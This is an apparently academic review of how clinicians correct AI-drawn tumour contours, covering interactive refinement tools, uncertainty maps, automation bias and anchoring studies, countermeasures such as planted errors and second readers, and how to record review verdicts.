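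Four radiation oncologists and seven doctoral researchers corrected tumour masks for six patients, once with the brush and once with the AI pencil, at least a week apart. The researchers had no clinical expertise, so they could see the reference mask and tried to reproduce it. The oncologists relied on their own judgement. The AI pencil reduced correction time by 5% to 78% for the researchers and by 16% to 97% for the oncologists. Varian, which makes radiotherapy planning software, funded the work.

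Mody chose five of the patients because their initial masks were poor. On these patients, the oncologists saved between 40% and 97% of their time, compared with 16% to 42% on the one patient whose initial mask was good. A department whose model usually produces good masks should therefore expect savings closer to the 16% to 42% range.

Mody scored each oncologist's progress against that person's own final mask, so the results show how fast the oncologists finished but not whether their masks were right. Different oncologists using the same tool agreed well, with an average Dice score of 0.89 for the brush and 0.90 for the AI pencil. When the same oncologist corrected the same tumour with both tools, the two final masks overlapped less, with an average of 0.81.

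Mody considers the masks from the two tools similar, and suggests that the differences may reflect the lack of MRI scans and clinical notes that oncologists normally have. But different oncologists lacked the same information and still agreed at about 0.9. Another explanation is that the tool affects where people stop editing. With the brush, everyone edits the same initial mask, while the AI pencil moves everyone's mask towards the refinement network's output. Agreement would then be high within each tool and lower between them, which is what Mody found. To confirm this, researchers would need to know how much an oncologist's masks differ when they use the same tool twice.

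### Uneven gains after the first scribble

Mody found that the AI pencil usually improved a mask sharply and then levelled off, while the brush improved it slowly and steadily. Scharn (2026), in *Multi-Metric Clinical Validation of an Auto-Contour Refinement Tool in Head-and-Neck Radiotherapy*, examined this pattern with the same networks and six non-experts who could see the reference mask, but left one participant out of the comparison between tools. In the first 5% of a session, the other five achieved 27.4% of their total Dice improvement with the AI pencil and 6.4% with the brush.

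They still produced slightly better final masks with the brush, with a mean Dice score of 0.948 compared with 0.930. After the early gains, further scribbles sometimes made the mask worse, mostly near the top and bottom of the tumour, around air cavities, in areas where a dental implant distorted the CT image, and when the user scribbled in the wrong place.

For one patient, the first correction lowered the whole mask's Dice score from 0.865 to 0.759 because the network removed correctly outlined tumour along with the error. This patient had the best initial mask of the six. The tumour curved around an air cavity and appeared as two separate pieces on some slices, which may have led the network to remove too much.

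In a separate test, Scharn gave all six participants the same slice from this patient and asked for one scribble. The Dice score fell by about 0.10 for every participant. On an easier slice from another patient, it rose by 0.13 to 0.14 for all six, although some traced the edge of the error, some covered the whole area and one made a compact mark. How people scribbled therefore mattered much less than which tumour they were correcting.

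Reviewers could use the AI pencil for large errors and switch to the brush for the last details. If a mask needs only a small repair, starting with the brush is safer.

### How one scribble changes distant slices

A scribble on one slice can change the mask far from that spot, which a reviewer might not expect. The network recalculates every voxel in the volume from all its inputs, and nothing in that calculation keeps the rest of the mask fixed. Because it is trained to match the whole tumour more closely, the network learns to make changes far from the scribble if they tend to improve the overall result.

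Scharn measured these changes with the Dice score between the masks before and after a scribble, counting only slices beyond a chosen distance. A score of 1 means nothing changed in those slices. After a single scribble, the score for slices more than 10 mm away averaged 0.61 for the easier patient and 0.63 for the harder one. If the two masks were the same size in that region, a score of 0.61 would mean that 39% of the old mask had disappeared and an equal volume had appeared elsewhere.

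Many of these changes were improvements, since the easier patient's mask became much better overall. But a reviewer watching only the scribbled slice could not tell whether distant parts of the mask had improved or worsened. With the brush, the score for distant slices was always exactly 1.

Almost all the large changes occurred in the first few corrections. In the session that Scharn describes in detail, later scribbles changed distant slices by at most 0.02, and other patients followed the same pattern. Mody's explanation for the early drop in one patient also fits this result. One network produces the initial mask and a second produces the refined mask, and the two would outline the same tumour differently even if the reviewer changed nothing. The first scribble partly replaces the first network's mask with the second's. Later scribbles have less to replace because the current mask already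 comes from the second network.

If a reviewer has checked slices 1 to 30 and then scribbles on slice 31, the network may change the mask on slices already checked. The software could highlight every voxel that changed and list the slices that need another look. It could also let the reviewer lock finished slices, so that their masks stay the same whatever the network returns. An undo button is essential because one bad scribble can do more damage than one bad brush stroke.

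Mody's records suggest that many users spent time rechecking slices. The non-experts scrolled through more slices with the AI pencil than with the brush in 27 of 42 comparisons, and the oncologists did so in 8 of 24. Most of the time saved came from clicking and painting less, not from looking at fewer slices.

### General-purpose interactive tools

The AI pencil works only on the kind of tumour and images that its developers trained it on. Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues (2025) trained *nnInteractive* to outline almost any structure that a user marks, using 64,518 volumes from more than 120 public datasets, including CT, MRI and PET scans. Users can combine points, scribbles, boxes and lassos (loose loops around the tumour) on any slice in any direction. Each type of mark can mean either "include this" or "leave this out". Like the AI pencil, the network also takes its own latest mask as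 input and returns a complete three-dimensional mask.

A click on a liver tumour can be ambiguous, because the user may want the tumour alone or the whole liver including the tumour. Isensee and colleagues randomly combined labels during training so that the network would learn to resolve this ambiguity from further marks. In their tests on 14 datasets, the tool was more accurate than earlier interactive models, and the lasso was the most useful type of mark. A lasso takes about as much effort to draw as a box but includes less of the surrounding tissue.

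Two features affect how far a correction spreads and how long it lasts. If the new mask reaches the border of the region the network is processing, the software zooms out in steps until the structure fits, so one mark can extend the mask well beyond the area around that mark. Whenever the user adds a mark, the software multiplies the strength of all earlier marks by 0.9, so after ten more marks the first retains about 35% of its original strength. The current mask should preserve most of what that first mark achieved, but a careful reviewer would recheck early corrections before accepting the result.

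The review *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes tools of this kind as well suited to visible tumours, whose shapes vary widely between patients. According to the review, the tools are mainly useful for refining individual cases, while specialised models remain better suited to routinely processing many scans.

Hi-Seg adapts another general-purpose model, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), to lung nodules. A left-click adds a missed area to the mask and a right-click removes a wrongly included one, but each mask covers only one slice. Dong and colleagues tested it on CT scans from 1,179 patients with five users: a senior radiologist, a medical student and three people without medical training. The users' average Dice score was 0.84 on patients from one hospital and 0.87 on patients from 12 hospitals.

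Repeated correction accounted for much of SAM's accuracy. SAM scored 0.45 without any clicks, 0.65 after one round of clicks, and 0.85 after repeated rounds of checking the result and clicking again. Simulated users who also made repeated corrections reached only 0.75. Testing interactive tools only with simulated clicks may therefore give a misleading estimate of how well clinicians would do.

The benefit depended on the user's experience. Compared with drawing by hand, Hi-Seg increased the accuracy of the non-medical users by 3.8%, the radiologist by 1.4% and the student by 1.2%. It cut the time by about 30% for the student and the non-medical users, but the radiologist became slightly slower. Dong and colleagues suggest that the radiologist was already fast by hand and had to learn a different way of working. When the radiologist outlined one nodule seven times, the number of clicks fell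 from 14 to 3, though familiarity with that nodule must have helped.

The small accuracy gains need some caution because the reference masks may favour Hi-Seg. For the test patients, a radiologist marked the centre of each nodule, and software that included a U-Net produced the first version of the mask, which may therefore resemble another model's contour more than a hand-drawn one. The non-medical users failed most often on ground-glass nodules, whose hazy edges blend into normal lung, so these nodules still needed an expert even with interactive software.

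### Uncertainty maps and their accuracy

*A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* gives the usual reason for showing reviewers an uncertainty map, which is that the model is most likely to make mistakes where it is unsure. For this to work, errors must be concentrated in those areas. Reviewers must also produce better masks with the map than without it, which an accurate map does not guarantee.

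Uncertainty estimates from older methods were often inaccurate. *Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation* found that they were well calibrated across a whole dataset but not for individual patients, because overconfidence in some patients cancelled out underconfidence in others. They were also unreliable for locating errors voxel by voxel, but combining them over a whole scan did help to identify failed masks. Uncertainty might therefore be more useful to a department for deciding which cases need the closest review than for showing reviewers where to look.

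Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, developed a newer method at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for meningiomas, the most common primary brain tumours. For each voxel, a network outputs two numbers, the evidence that it is tumour (*e*₁) and the evidence that it is not (*e*₀). Together they define a distribution of possible tumour probabilities, with the mean

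$$\bar{p}=\frac{e_1+1}{e_0+e_1+2}$$

A voxel with evidence of 3 for tumour and 1 against has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18. A voxel with evidence of 30 for and 10 against has a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Both belong to the ordinary mask because their means exceed 0.5, but the range of plausible values for the first voxel extends below 0.5. Guennoun and colleagues combine five networks, so the range also widens where the networks disagree.

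They then calculate a range for the tumour's volume. The lower limit counts only voxels whose whole 95% range lies above 0.5, and the upper limit counts every voxel whose range reaches 0.5. A well-calibrated volume range should contain the reference volume in 95% of cases. With a mixture of network designs, the range contained it in 93% of 68 scans from UCSF but in only 72.8% of 353 patients from Duke University. The median Dice score was 0.93 at both centres, so the masks were still accurate at Duke, but the uncertainty estimates were much too confident. Different image preparation at Duke may explain part of the drop. A hospital that adopts such a model needs to check its uncertainty estimates on local scans even if the masks look good.

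The reference masks may also have made the UCSF result look better than it was. Guennoun and colleagues describe them in one place as manual and in another as existing masks that a neuroradiologist reviewed and corrected. If a model drew the originals, the references are not independent.

Uncertainty was highest along the tumour's border and beside veins or scar tissue that contrast dye also brightens, where neuroradiologists also find the edge hard to judge. Guennoun and colleagues illustrate this agreement with example cases but give no score for it in the main paper. They did not test how the uncertainty maps affect clinicians' work.

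### Do uncertainty maps improve the review?

Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) tested uncertainty maps on clinicians in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation*. Four experienced radiation oncologists corrected masks of the rectum and the clinical target volume (CTV) on MRI scans of 35 patients with prostate cancer. A CTV contains the visible tumour and any nearby tissue that may hold microscopic disease. In this study, it was the prostate gland. At least four weeks later, the oncologists corrected the same original masks again, this time with an uncertainty map.

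The map showed how much ten networks, trained on different portions of the data, disagreed about each voxel. Voxels were blue where the networks gave similar values and red where they differed widely. The map would also be blue where all ten made the same mistake.

Three of the oncologists became faster with the map. Their median times per patient fell from 4.5 to 3.8 minutes, from 7 to 6, and from 6 to 4. The fourth estimated 7 minutes for both rounds. In the prostate, the map's main effect was in the areas of lowest uncertainty, where the oncologists changed 50% fewer voxels than before. Rogowski and colleagues had expected it to draw attention to the uncertain areas. There was no clear trend for the rectum.

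In the patient with the largest change, one oncologist's corrected prostate mask had a Dice score of 0.91 with the model's original in the first round and 0.98 in the second. In the second round, the oncologist left alone much of the contour they had changed in the first. One participant worried that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the map's coloured area. Another, who did not find the map helpful, still gave lower confidence ratings for both organs when using it.

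These results do not show whether the corrections improved. There were no independent masks to compare them with, so the edits that the oncologists no longer made could have been unnecessary or could have been ones the patients needed. The map always came in the second round, so the oncologists may have edited less because they had done the task before. The model's masks were also very good to begin with, with typical Dice scores of 0.97 to 0.99 between the original and corrected versions. A tumour with an unclear edge would give reviewers much more to correct, and the map might affect them differently.

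How the software displays the map could matter too. Rogowski and colleagues cite one study in which oncologists preferred a rainbow of colours and another in which oncologists and radiation therapists preferred a simple two-level map. These preferences don't show which display leads to better masks.

An invented example shows how a map could either help or harm. Suppose a reviewer without a map finds 60% of the errors, wherever they are. With the map, the reviewer finds 90% of the errors in areas marked as uncertain but only 30% elsewhere. If *c* is the share of errors that lie in the marked areas, the reviewer now finds

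$$0.9c+0.3(1-c)=0.3+0.6c$$

of all errors. This exceeds 60% only if *c* is above one half. At *c* = 0.8, the reviewer finds 78% of the errors, but at *c* = 0.3, only 48%. The map therefore has to be accurate enough to make up for the attention it draws away from everything else. Even when it helps overall, most of the errors that remain may be in areas that it marks as certain. At *c* = 0.8, the reviewer misses 8% of all errors in the marked areas and 14% elsewhere.

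To measure how an uncertainty map affects corrections, researchers could give reviewers masks with known errors, including some in areas the map shows as certain. Each reviewer would correct some masks with the map and others without it, in random order, and the researchers would compare the results with independent masks.

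## Checking whether reviewers correct the model's errors

A reviewer can miss an error in the model's mask or correct it only partly. Either way, at least some of the error remains in the reviewed mask. To measure how much remains, researchers have to separate the reviewer's own opinion from the model's influence.

### Automation bias and anchoring in contours

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) write in *Stuck on Suggestions* that automation bias can cause omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, and commission errors, where they adopt a wrong output without checking it. In a tumour mask, an omission error might be a second tumour that neither the model nor the reviewer marked. A commission error might be a blood vessel that the model included and the reviewer left in.

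Researchers measure automation bias by counting the cases in which a clinician was right alone but wrong after seeing the software's answer. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. Earlier studies in other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%.

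A contour is rarely just right or wrong, so anchoring, the pull of the starting contour on the final one, is often the more useful measure. Let *I* be where a reviewer would draw the tumour's edge alone, *A* the position of the model's contour and *F* the position after correction, all in millimetres along a line at right angles to the tumour's surface. The weight of advice is then

$$w=\frac{F-I}{A-I}$$

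A weight of 0 means the model's contour had no effect, and a weight of 1 means the reviewer adopted it completely. The residual error fraction is the share of the model's error that remains after review. If the true edge is at 0, this fraction equals *F*/*A*.

Suppose the model's contour lies 10 mm outside the true edge and the reviewer alone would have drawn it 2 mm outside. If the corrected contour ends up 7 mm outside, the residual error fraction is 7/10, or 70%, but the weight of advice is 5/8, or about 63%, because the reviewer would have made part of that error anyway. In this example, the two measures would be equal only if the reviewer alone would have drawn the edge correctly.

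Reviewers can reasonably give the model some weight. If it is about as accurate as the reviewer and makes unrelated errors, moving halfway towards its answer is sensible. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. In their own experiment, experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one, and gave it more weight under time pressure. Relying on the model does harm when reviewers give it as much weight where it is wrong as where it is right.

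### What a study needs to detect them

To tell whether reviewers kept the model's errors, researchers need a reference that the model did not influence. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the choice of reference can matter. In the study, 51 high-school students classified 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect AI trained on labels from a public image collection. Measured against labels from the same collection, the students' accuracy was 60.4% without the AI and 65.3% with it.

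A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing the labels or the AI's answers, and placed 23 of the 50 in an ambiguous middle grade. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. Dropping nearly half the images also made a real gain harder to detect, and the three readers often disagreed before settling on a grade. The students weren't clinicians and didn't outline anything, but reference masks made by editing a model's output carry the same risk.

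Researchers also need to show reviewers the same case with different starting contours. If a reviewer always gives the starting contour the weight *w*, the final position is *wA* + (1 − *w*)*I*. For two starting contours of the same case, the reviewer's own opinion cancels out:

$$F_1-F_2=w\,(A_1-A_2)$$

The true edge doesn't appear in this equation either, so researchers can detect anchoring without a reference. They do need one to find out whether anchoring made the masks worse.

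With only one starting contour, the results are harder to interpret. In *Validation of Varian's SmartAdapt® deformable image registration algorithm for clinical application*, radiation oncologists modified contours that an algorithm had transferred to a repeat CT scan, and also drew the same structures from scratch. The modified contours had an average Dice score of 0.93 against the algorithm's, and the ones drawn from scratch overlapped less in nearly all cases. The study attributes this to a probable bias towards approving the algorithm's work, though a clinician who outlines a structure twice never draws exactly the same contour. Even if that is right, closeness to the algorithm could mean either that the oncologists kept its errors or that it helped them find the edge.

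### An experiment on bladder cancer targets

Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) used both an outside reference and several starting contours in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*. In online adaptive radiotherapy, the hospital scans the patient at the start of each treatment session and adjusts the plan to that day's anatomy. The bladder changes shape as it fills, so software has to transfer the clinical target volume (CTV) from an earlier scan to the new one, and a physician then corrects it.

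The researchers screened 213 treatment sessions for places where two transfer algorithms put the edge of the CTV more than 5 mm apart. They chose 13 such stretches of contour, or segments, from ten sessions. Each was close to a landmark, such as bone or a calcification in the prostate. They aligned the two scans at that landmark, then copied the correct edge from the earlier scan to the later one and used it as the reference.

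Each case had three possible starting contours. The first method deformed the old CTV to follow changes in the bladder and rectum, the second also used image brightness, and the third copied the old CTV onto the new scan. An AI model had outlined the bladder and rectum on the new scan, so AI guided the first two methods but didn't draw the target itself.

Thirteen physicians corrected every case three times, once from each starting contour, in three sessions within three months. The order was random, and the physicians knew neither the patient nor the algorithm. They saw the earlier scan with its correct contour beside the new scan, and had up to 100 minutes for ten cases.

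After correction, the worse of the first two starting contours was still worse in 151 of 169 comparisons, or 89.4% (95% confidence interval 83.7% to 93.6%). If the corrections had removed the algorithms' influence, it would have stayed worse about half the time. The physicians did respond to the larger errors, moving the worse contour further in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but usually not far enough to make up the difference.

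On average, 70% of the starting error remained after correction, so a contour that began 10 mm too far out ended about 7 mm too far out. The fraction ranged from 43% for the best physician to 103% for the worst, who on average removed none of the error. Physicians with two to four years of contouring experience left 13 percentage points less of the error than those with six months to two years, a difference of 1.3 mm on a 10 mm error. Physicians with more than four years did no better than those with two to four.

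The physicians may have left some errors deliberately because they considered them harmless. But half of the pairs of starting contours were more than about 7 mm apart, and at a residual fraction of 70%, a 7 mm gap shrinks only to about 5 mm. Tolerance alone would explain the result only if the physicians considered errors of several millimetres harmless.

Guberina and colleagues also examined the rest of each target, where the first two algorithms usually differed by less than 2 mm. They had no reference there, so they compared the two corrected contours with each other and found that about 75% of the original distance between them remained. Anchoring therefore also occurred outside the large disagreements the researchers had selected, although leaving a difference of 2 mm is easier to defend than leaving 7 mm.

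### How the remaining errors affected the dose

Guberina and colleagues calculated the dose to the parts of the target that lay outside the contour drawn by the first algorithm, which was the worse one in 11 of the 13 segments. They used the equivalent uniform dose, the even dose that would have the same effect on the tumour as the uneven dose it receives. A small underdosed area lowers this figure sharply.

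With a 3 mm safety margin around the uncorrected target, 38% of these missed parts received an equivalent dose below 95%. After correction, this fell to 23% with the same margin, 15% with 5 mm and 8% with 7 mm. There were only 13 segments, so each percentage represents a handful of cases. The corrected figures come from a consensus of all the physicians' contours, so some individual physicians' results were probably worse.

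The missed parts were small, with a median of 1.4% of the target after correction. If the errors fall in different places from session to session, they partly average out over a course of treatment. But in these patients the bladder tended to keep filling during the session, so some errors may have recurred in the same place. Guberina and colleagues recommend that planners widen the margin to allow for errors that remain after review.

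### How far the bladder result applies

All the physicians worked at one hospital, and the researchers chose segments where the algorithms disagreed strongly, so the 89.4% does not estimate how often ordinary review fails. A CTV allows for microscopic disease, which has no visible edge, so reviewers may trust the starting contour more than they would for a tumour with a sharp border.

A neural network that outlines tumours directly may make errors that are easier or harder to spot than those of an algorithm that transfers an old contour. The physicians also had a correct contour to copy from, which a radiologist reviewing a new tumour doesn't have. That should have made their task easier, but it also made it different, so the 70% figure shouldn't be applied to diagnostic radiology.

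The results show that a worse starting contour leads to a worse final one. They don't show that the physicians would have done better without a starting contour, because no one in the experiment drew the target from scratch.

### Prostate masks that agreed more but were less accurate

Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, compared corrected masks with hand-drawn ones. Two oncologists, each with more than ten years' experience, outlined the CTV (the whole prostate and its capsule) twice by hand on CT scans of 15 patients. Two months later, they outlined it twice more by correcting the output of a commercial AI model. A panel of a radiologist and two oncologists drew the reference masks together. The comparison with the panel's masks included ten more patients.

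| Average Dice score for the CTV | Drawn by hand | Corrected from the model |
|---|---|---|
| First oncologist, two attempts compared | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Second oncologist, two attempts compared | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| The two oncologists compared | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| First oncologist compared with the panel | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist compared with the panel | 0.83 | 0.80 |

With the model's help, both oncologists agreed more with themselves and with each other, but less with the panel. The model's uncorrected masks scored 0.74 against the panel. Each oncologist's corrections closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between that score and the score they got when drawing masks by hand.

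The effect depended on the organ. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clear edges on CT, the corrected masks overlapped with the panel's masks about as well as the hand-drawn ones did, or slightly better. For the rectum, the first oncologist's overlap score fell from 0.84 to 0.81 and the second's stayed at 0.86.

The corrections always came second, so familiarity with the patients should have helped the corrected masks if it had any effect. A greater concern is that the study included only two oncologists and one product. Some of the reported surface distances are also hard to believe, such as a spread of only 0.1 mm across 25 patients whose CT slices were 3 to 5 mm apart. The Dice scores are therefore probably more reliable.

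Arjmandi and colleagues suggest automation bias as one explanation. Another is that the oncologists knowingly accepted masks that were good enough for treatment. If so, a department could set a stricter limit for accepting masks, but this wouldn't help with errors that reviewers don't notice. Interviewing reviewers after they finish, or recording their decisions as they work, could help to distinguish the two explanations.

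The researchers made a new plan for each set of masks and calculated how well the dose covered the mask the plan was made for. Coverage was similar for all the sets, but this doesn't show that the masks were equally accurate, because a plan could cover a misplaced mask perfectly and still miss part of the prostate.

They also took plans made for the panel's masks and calculated the dose to the oncologists' masks. The corrected masks sometimes had better dose coverage than the hand-drawn ones, even though they matched the panel's masks less well. The corrected masks were too small around the middle of the prostate, so a larger share of their volume lay within the high-dose region. A mask that leaves out part of the target can therefore appear better covered than one that includes too much.

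### Why closer agreement has two explanations

Reviewers may agree more closely because they have settled on a better common standard, or because they have all stayed close to the same error. In an invented example, one reviewer working alone draws the edge 2 mm too far in (−2 mm), and another draws it 2 mm too far out (+2 mm). Both then correct a model's contour and give it a weight of 0.5, so each corrected edge falls halfway between the model's edge and the one that reviewer would have drawn alone.

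| Starting contour | First reviewer ends at | Second reviewer ends at | Distance between them | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 mm | +2 mm | 4 mm | 2 mm |
| Model, correct | −1 mm | +1 mm | 2 mm | 1 mm |
| Model, 6 mm too far out | +2 mm | +4 mm | 2 mm | 3 mm |

The model's starting contour halves the distance between the reviewers, whether it is correct or bad. Their average error also halves when the contour is correct, but rises by half when it is bad. Someone who measured only the reviewers' agreement couldn't tell the two cases apart.

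The same reasoning gives a limit on how wrong a model can be before it makes a reviewer less accurate. Suppose the reviewer's own contours are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the model's contour is off by *a*. After correction, the average squared error is *w*²*a*² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*², compared with *σ*² by hand. The model therefore helps only if

$$a<\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2-w}{w}}$$

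With a weight of 0.7, the limit is about 1.4*σ*. A reviewer who typically errs by 2 mm would do better with the model where its error is below about 2.7 mm, and worse where it is larger. With a weight of 0.43, the limit rises to 3.8 mm. On most of a contour, an anchored reviewer can therefore be more accurate than when drawing by hand, but less accurate on the part where the model failed badly.

### What studies of agreement can establish

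*Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies in which clinicians edited automatic contours. Nearly all reported that clinicians agreed more closely than when they drew contours by hand. In one study of primary nasopharyngeal tumours, the average Dice score between eight oncologists rose from 0.70 to 0.80. The benefit was most consistent for organs with clear boundaries, such as the lungs and bladder, and smaller for structures such as the prostate bed, the area left after the prostate is removed.

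Darby and colleagues warn that some of the agreement may come from memory, because in several studies clinicians edited contours on scans they had outlined by hand only one to four weeks earlier. At least two of the 25 studies in the review tested for automation bias. The review lists only the study by Arjmandi and colleagues as explicitly assessing it, but *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool* also included a test.

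The atlas study used software that transfers contours from earlier patients whose scans resemble the new one. Four oncologists judged contours of the bladder, rectum, thigh-bone heads and pelvic lymph nodes that they had either drawn by hand or corrected from the software's output, without knowing which was which. The researchers mixed in other people's contours to keep the judgements impartial. The oncologists accepted both contours in 81 of 96 pairs and rejected both in 3. They accepted only the corrected contour in 8 pairs and only the hand-drawn one in 4, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39).

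The study's abstract describes this as no significant bias, but the fuller account says any bias was too small to detect with 96 pairs. The test counts only the 12 pairs with different verdicts. A split of 8 to 4 could easily arise by chance, and only a split of 10 to 2 or wider would have been significant.

The main problem is that the oncologists were judging whether contours were acceptable, and a larger sample would not have solved this. An oncologist who had left an error in place while editing might well accept it again. The software's contours were also fairly accurate, so there was little error to carry over into the edited versions. The result offers some reassurance that editing didn't produce obviously bad contours, but it provides little evidence about anchoring.

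Agreement and apparent accuracy can also rise together. In *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy*, a study of cervical cancer, oncologists from other hospitals outlined organs and target volumes with and without a model. Their average Dice score against the original manual contours rose from 0.76 to 0.82 with the model, and the scores varied less. This looks like useful standardisation, but if the model learned from the same clinicians who drew the original contours, it may have moved the oncologists' outlines closer to one hospital's style without making them match the tumour better.

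A direct test would be to give each reviewer the same tumour three times, weeks apart and in random order: once with a contour 5 mm too large, once with one 5 mm too small, and once with none. If the reviewers work towards a common standard, all three masks should be close to each other and to an independent reference. If they give the starting contour a weight of 0.7, the first two masks will be about 7 mm apart. The version without a contour would show whether correcting is more or less accurate than drawing by hand. Guberina and colleagues varied the starting contour and Arjmandi and colleagues included drawing by hand, but neither study did both.

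### Drawing before seeing the mask

Most of the proposed countermeasures come from diagnosis or from checks on finished radiotherapy plans, and there is little direct evidence that they make reviewed masks more accurate. One is the delayed display already described for the review screen. Baltay and colleagues tried a version in which the students entered a diagnosis and a confidence rating before seeing the AI's answer. They used the students' first answers to measure the AI's influence. They didn't compare the delayed display with an immediate one, so the experiment doesn't show that the delay reduces bias.

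If reviewers drew every tumour before seeing the model's mask, they would use up the time that the model is supposed to save. A department could ask them to draw first for a random tenth of patients. If drawing a tumour takes 20 minutes, this adds an average of 2 minutes per patient. The department would get independent masks and could calculate how much weight each reviewer gives to the model. For other patients, reviewers could draw the tumour's edge on two or three slices before the full mask appears. This would take little time, but its effect on anchoring is unknown.

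### Planting known errors

A department can also insert known errors into practice cases and see which ones reviewers catch. *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* applied this to software that plans radiotherapy automatically. Of five radiation therapists who checked CT scans, four caught every planted error. The fifth pointed out all the errors aloud but was distracted and approved every scan.

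The contour check went worse. The first physicist caught half of the errors, and then a software fault forced the researchers to start again with fewer cases. The smaller set contained one kind of error, missing CT slices, and none of the physicists caught it.

This is the closest of these tests to the review of masks, but it was small, and the missing slices were a fault in the scan rather than in a mask. It also measured whether people catch errors, not whether practice with planted errors makes them more careful later. A version for tumour masks could leave out a whole lesion, cut off one end of a tumour or include a nearby blood vessel. Because physicians often notice an error but correct only part of it, the score should include how much of each error they repair. Using archived scans would keep altered masks out of patients' treatment.

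### A second reader

Adding a second reader helps less if both people start from the same contour. When Guberina and colleagues merged the corrections of all 13 physicians into a consensus, about 62% of the starting error remained, compared with 70% for individual physicians, and that difference could be due to chance. Combining reviewers' corrections averages out their separate mistakes but can't remove an error that they all left in place.

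Evidence from radiotherapy planning supports this. Baroudi and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing plans as a group missed 45% of simulated errors. If two reviewers each missed 45% independently, both would miss about 20% of errors. If the same features of a plan misled them both, the share missed by both could be close to 45%.

*Development and validation of a checklist* cites research in which physicists' review of treatment plans caught 63% of errors, while a combination of checks, including physician and therapist reviews and radiation beam measurements, caught 97%. By analogy, a second reader of tumour masks should work from the scan without seeing the model's contour or the first reader's correction. Drawing a full mask independently takes a lot of time, so a department might reserve it for cases where a missed error would matter most.

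### Training and checklists

Baroudi and colleagues suggest teaching users when the software is unreliable. For TUM-SAM, this would include metastases with dead or fluid-filled centres. In the bladder experiment, the benefit of general experience stopped growing after the first few years, which suggests that experience can't replace such training. But Guberina and colleagues didn't test specific training, so its effect on contours is unknown.

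Reviewers may miss the warnings if they appear only in a manual. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* tested reviewers with planted errors in automated prostate plans and gave them no user guide, on the assumption that people often don't read one. A short checklist on the review screen would be harder to overlook.

Checklists have some support from experiments on treatment plans. One study developed a checklist for automatically generated plans. The first version helped physicists find more errors, but they strongly disliked its length. A much shorter version brought a similar improvement. A plan has definite items to check, such as the prescribed dose, whereas a contour can be slightly wrong anywhere along its edge. Checklists are therefore more likely to help with a missing lesion or a hole in a mask than with a contour that runs 3 mm too far out.

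### Withholding a poor mask

In the bladder experiment, better starting contours led to better final ones, so a department may gain more from withholding poor masks than from asking reviewers to check more carefully. The software would have to detect poor masks before anyone saw them, and it would miss some. A reviewer who rejects a bad mask may still remember where its edge ran when drawing the replacement. Asking a colleague who hasn't seen the mask to redraw the tumour would avoid this, but it would take up a second person's time.

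## Recording the verdict and the corrected mask

After a reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects a mask, the department has to store enough about the verdict for someone else to interpret it months later. Treatment and reporting need only the final mask, so clinical software may overwrite the model's version and keep no history. Nobody can then tell whether the reviewer moved the contour, or how far.

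### What a usable record contains

The record should include both the original and reviewed masks, because the difference between them shows what the reviewer changed. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms developed in-house. For three of these algorithms, the clinic keeps the masks that people have corrected and uses them to trace the causes of failures and build a dataset for future models.

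The record also needs to include the exact version of the model. If a department updates its model in March and pools the whole year's verdicts, errors that the update fixed will look like current ones.

Reviewers apply different thresholds, so the record has to identify who gave the verdict. Sometimes a different person corrects the mask. For four of the Mayo algorithms, radiologists can accept a result, reject it or send it for "rework", in which case an imaging specialist draws the new mask.

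The record should also include the reason for a rejection. Radiologists at Mayo often reject a result because the scan is too noisy, and without that reason a developer could mistake the rejection for a failure of the model.

Review time is useful to record if the software pauses the timer when the screen is idle. But a quick acceptance could mean that the mask was good or that the reviewer was careless, and a log of the slices they opened helps to show which. If a reviewer accepts a 40-slice mask after opening only three slices, the record should show that they accepted it without inspecting it. A mask that the software filed without any verdict needs a separate code.

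Here is an invented record for a liver metastasis, collected through the kind of screen controls described earlier:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scan | CT, portovenous phase, 3 mm slices |
| Model | liver tumour model, version 2.3.1 |
| Original mask | 12.4 cm³ on 10 slices, stored unchanged |
| Reviewer | radiologist R-07 |
| Display | mask visible from the start |
| Verdict | correct |
| Reason | blood vessel included, lower end of tumour missed |
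| Edits | 1.9 cm³ removed and 0.4 cm³ added, with the brush |
| Reviewed mask | 10.9 cm³ on 11 slices |
| Slices opened | 14, including two beyond each end of the original mask |
| Slices edited | 4 |
| Active time | 3 minutes 40 seconds |

The two masks share 10.5 cm³, so their Dice score is 2 × 10.5 / (12.4 + 10.9), or 0.90. The reviewer changed 2.3 cm³, but the volume fell by only 1.5 cm³ because the addition partly cancelled the removal. A database that stored only the two volumes would understate the correction.

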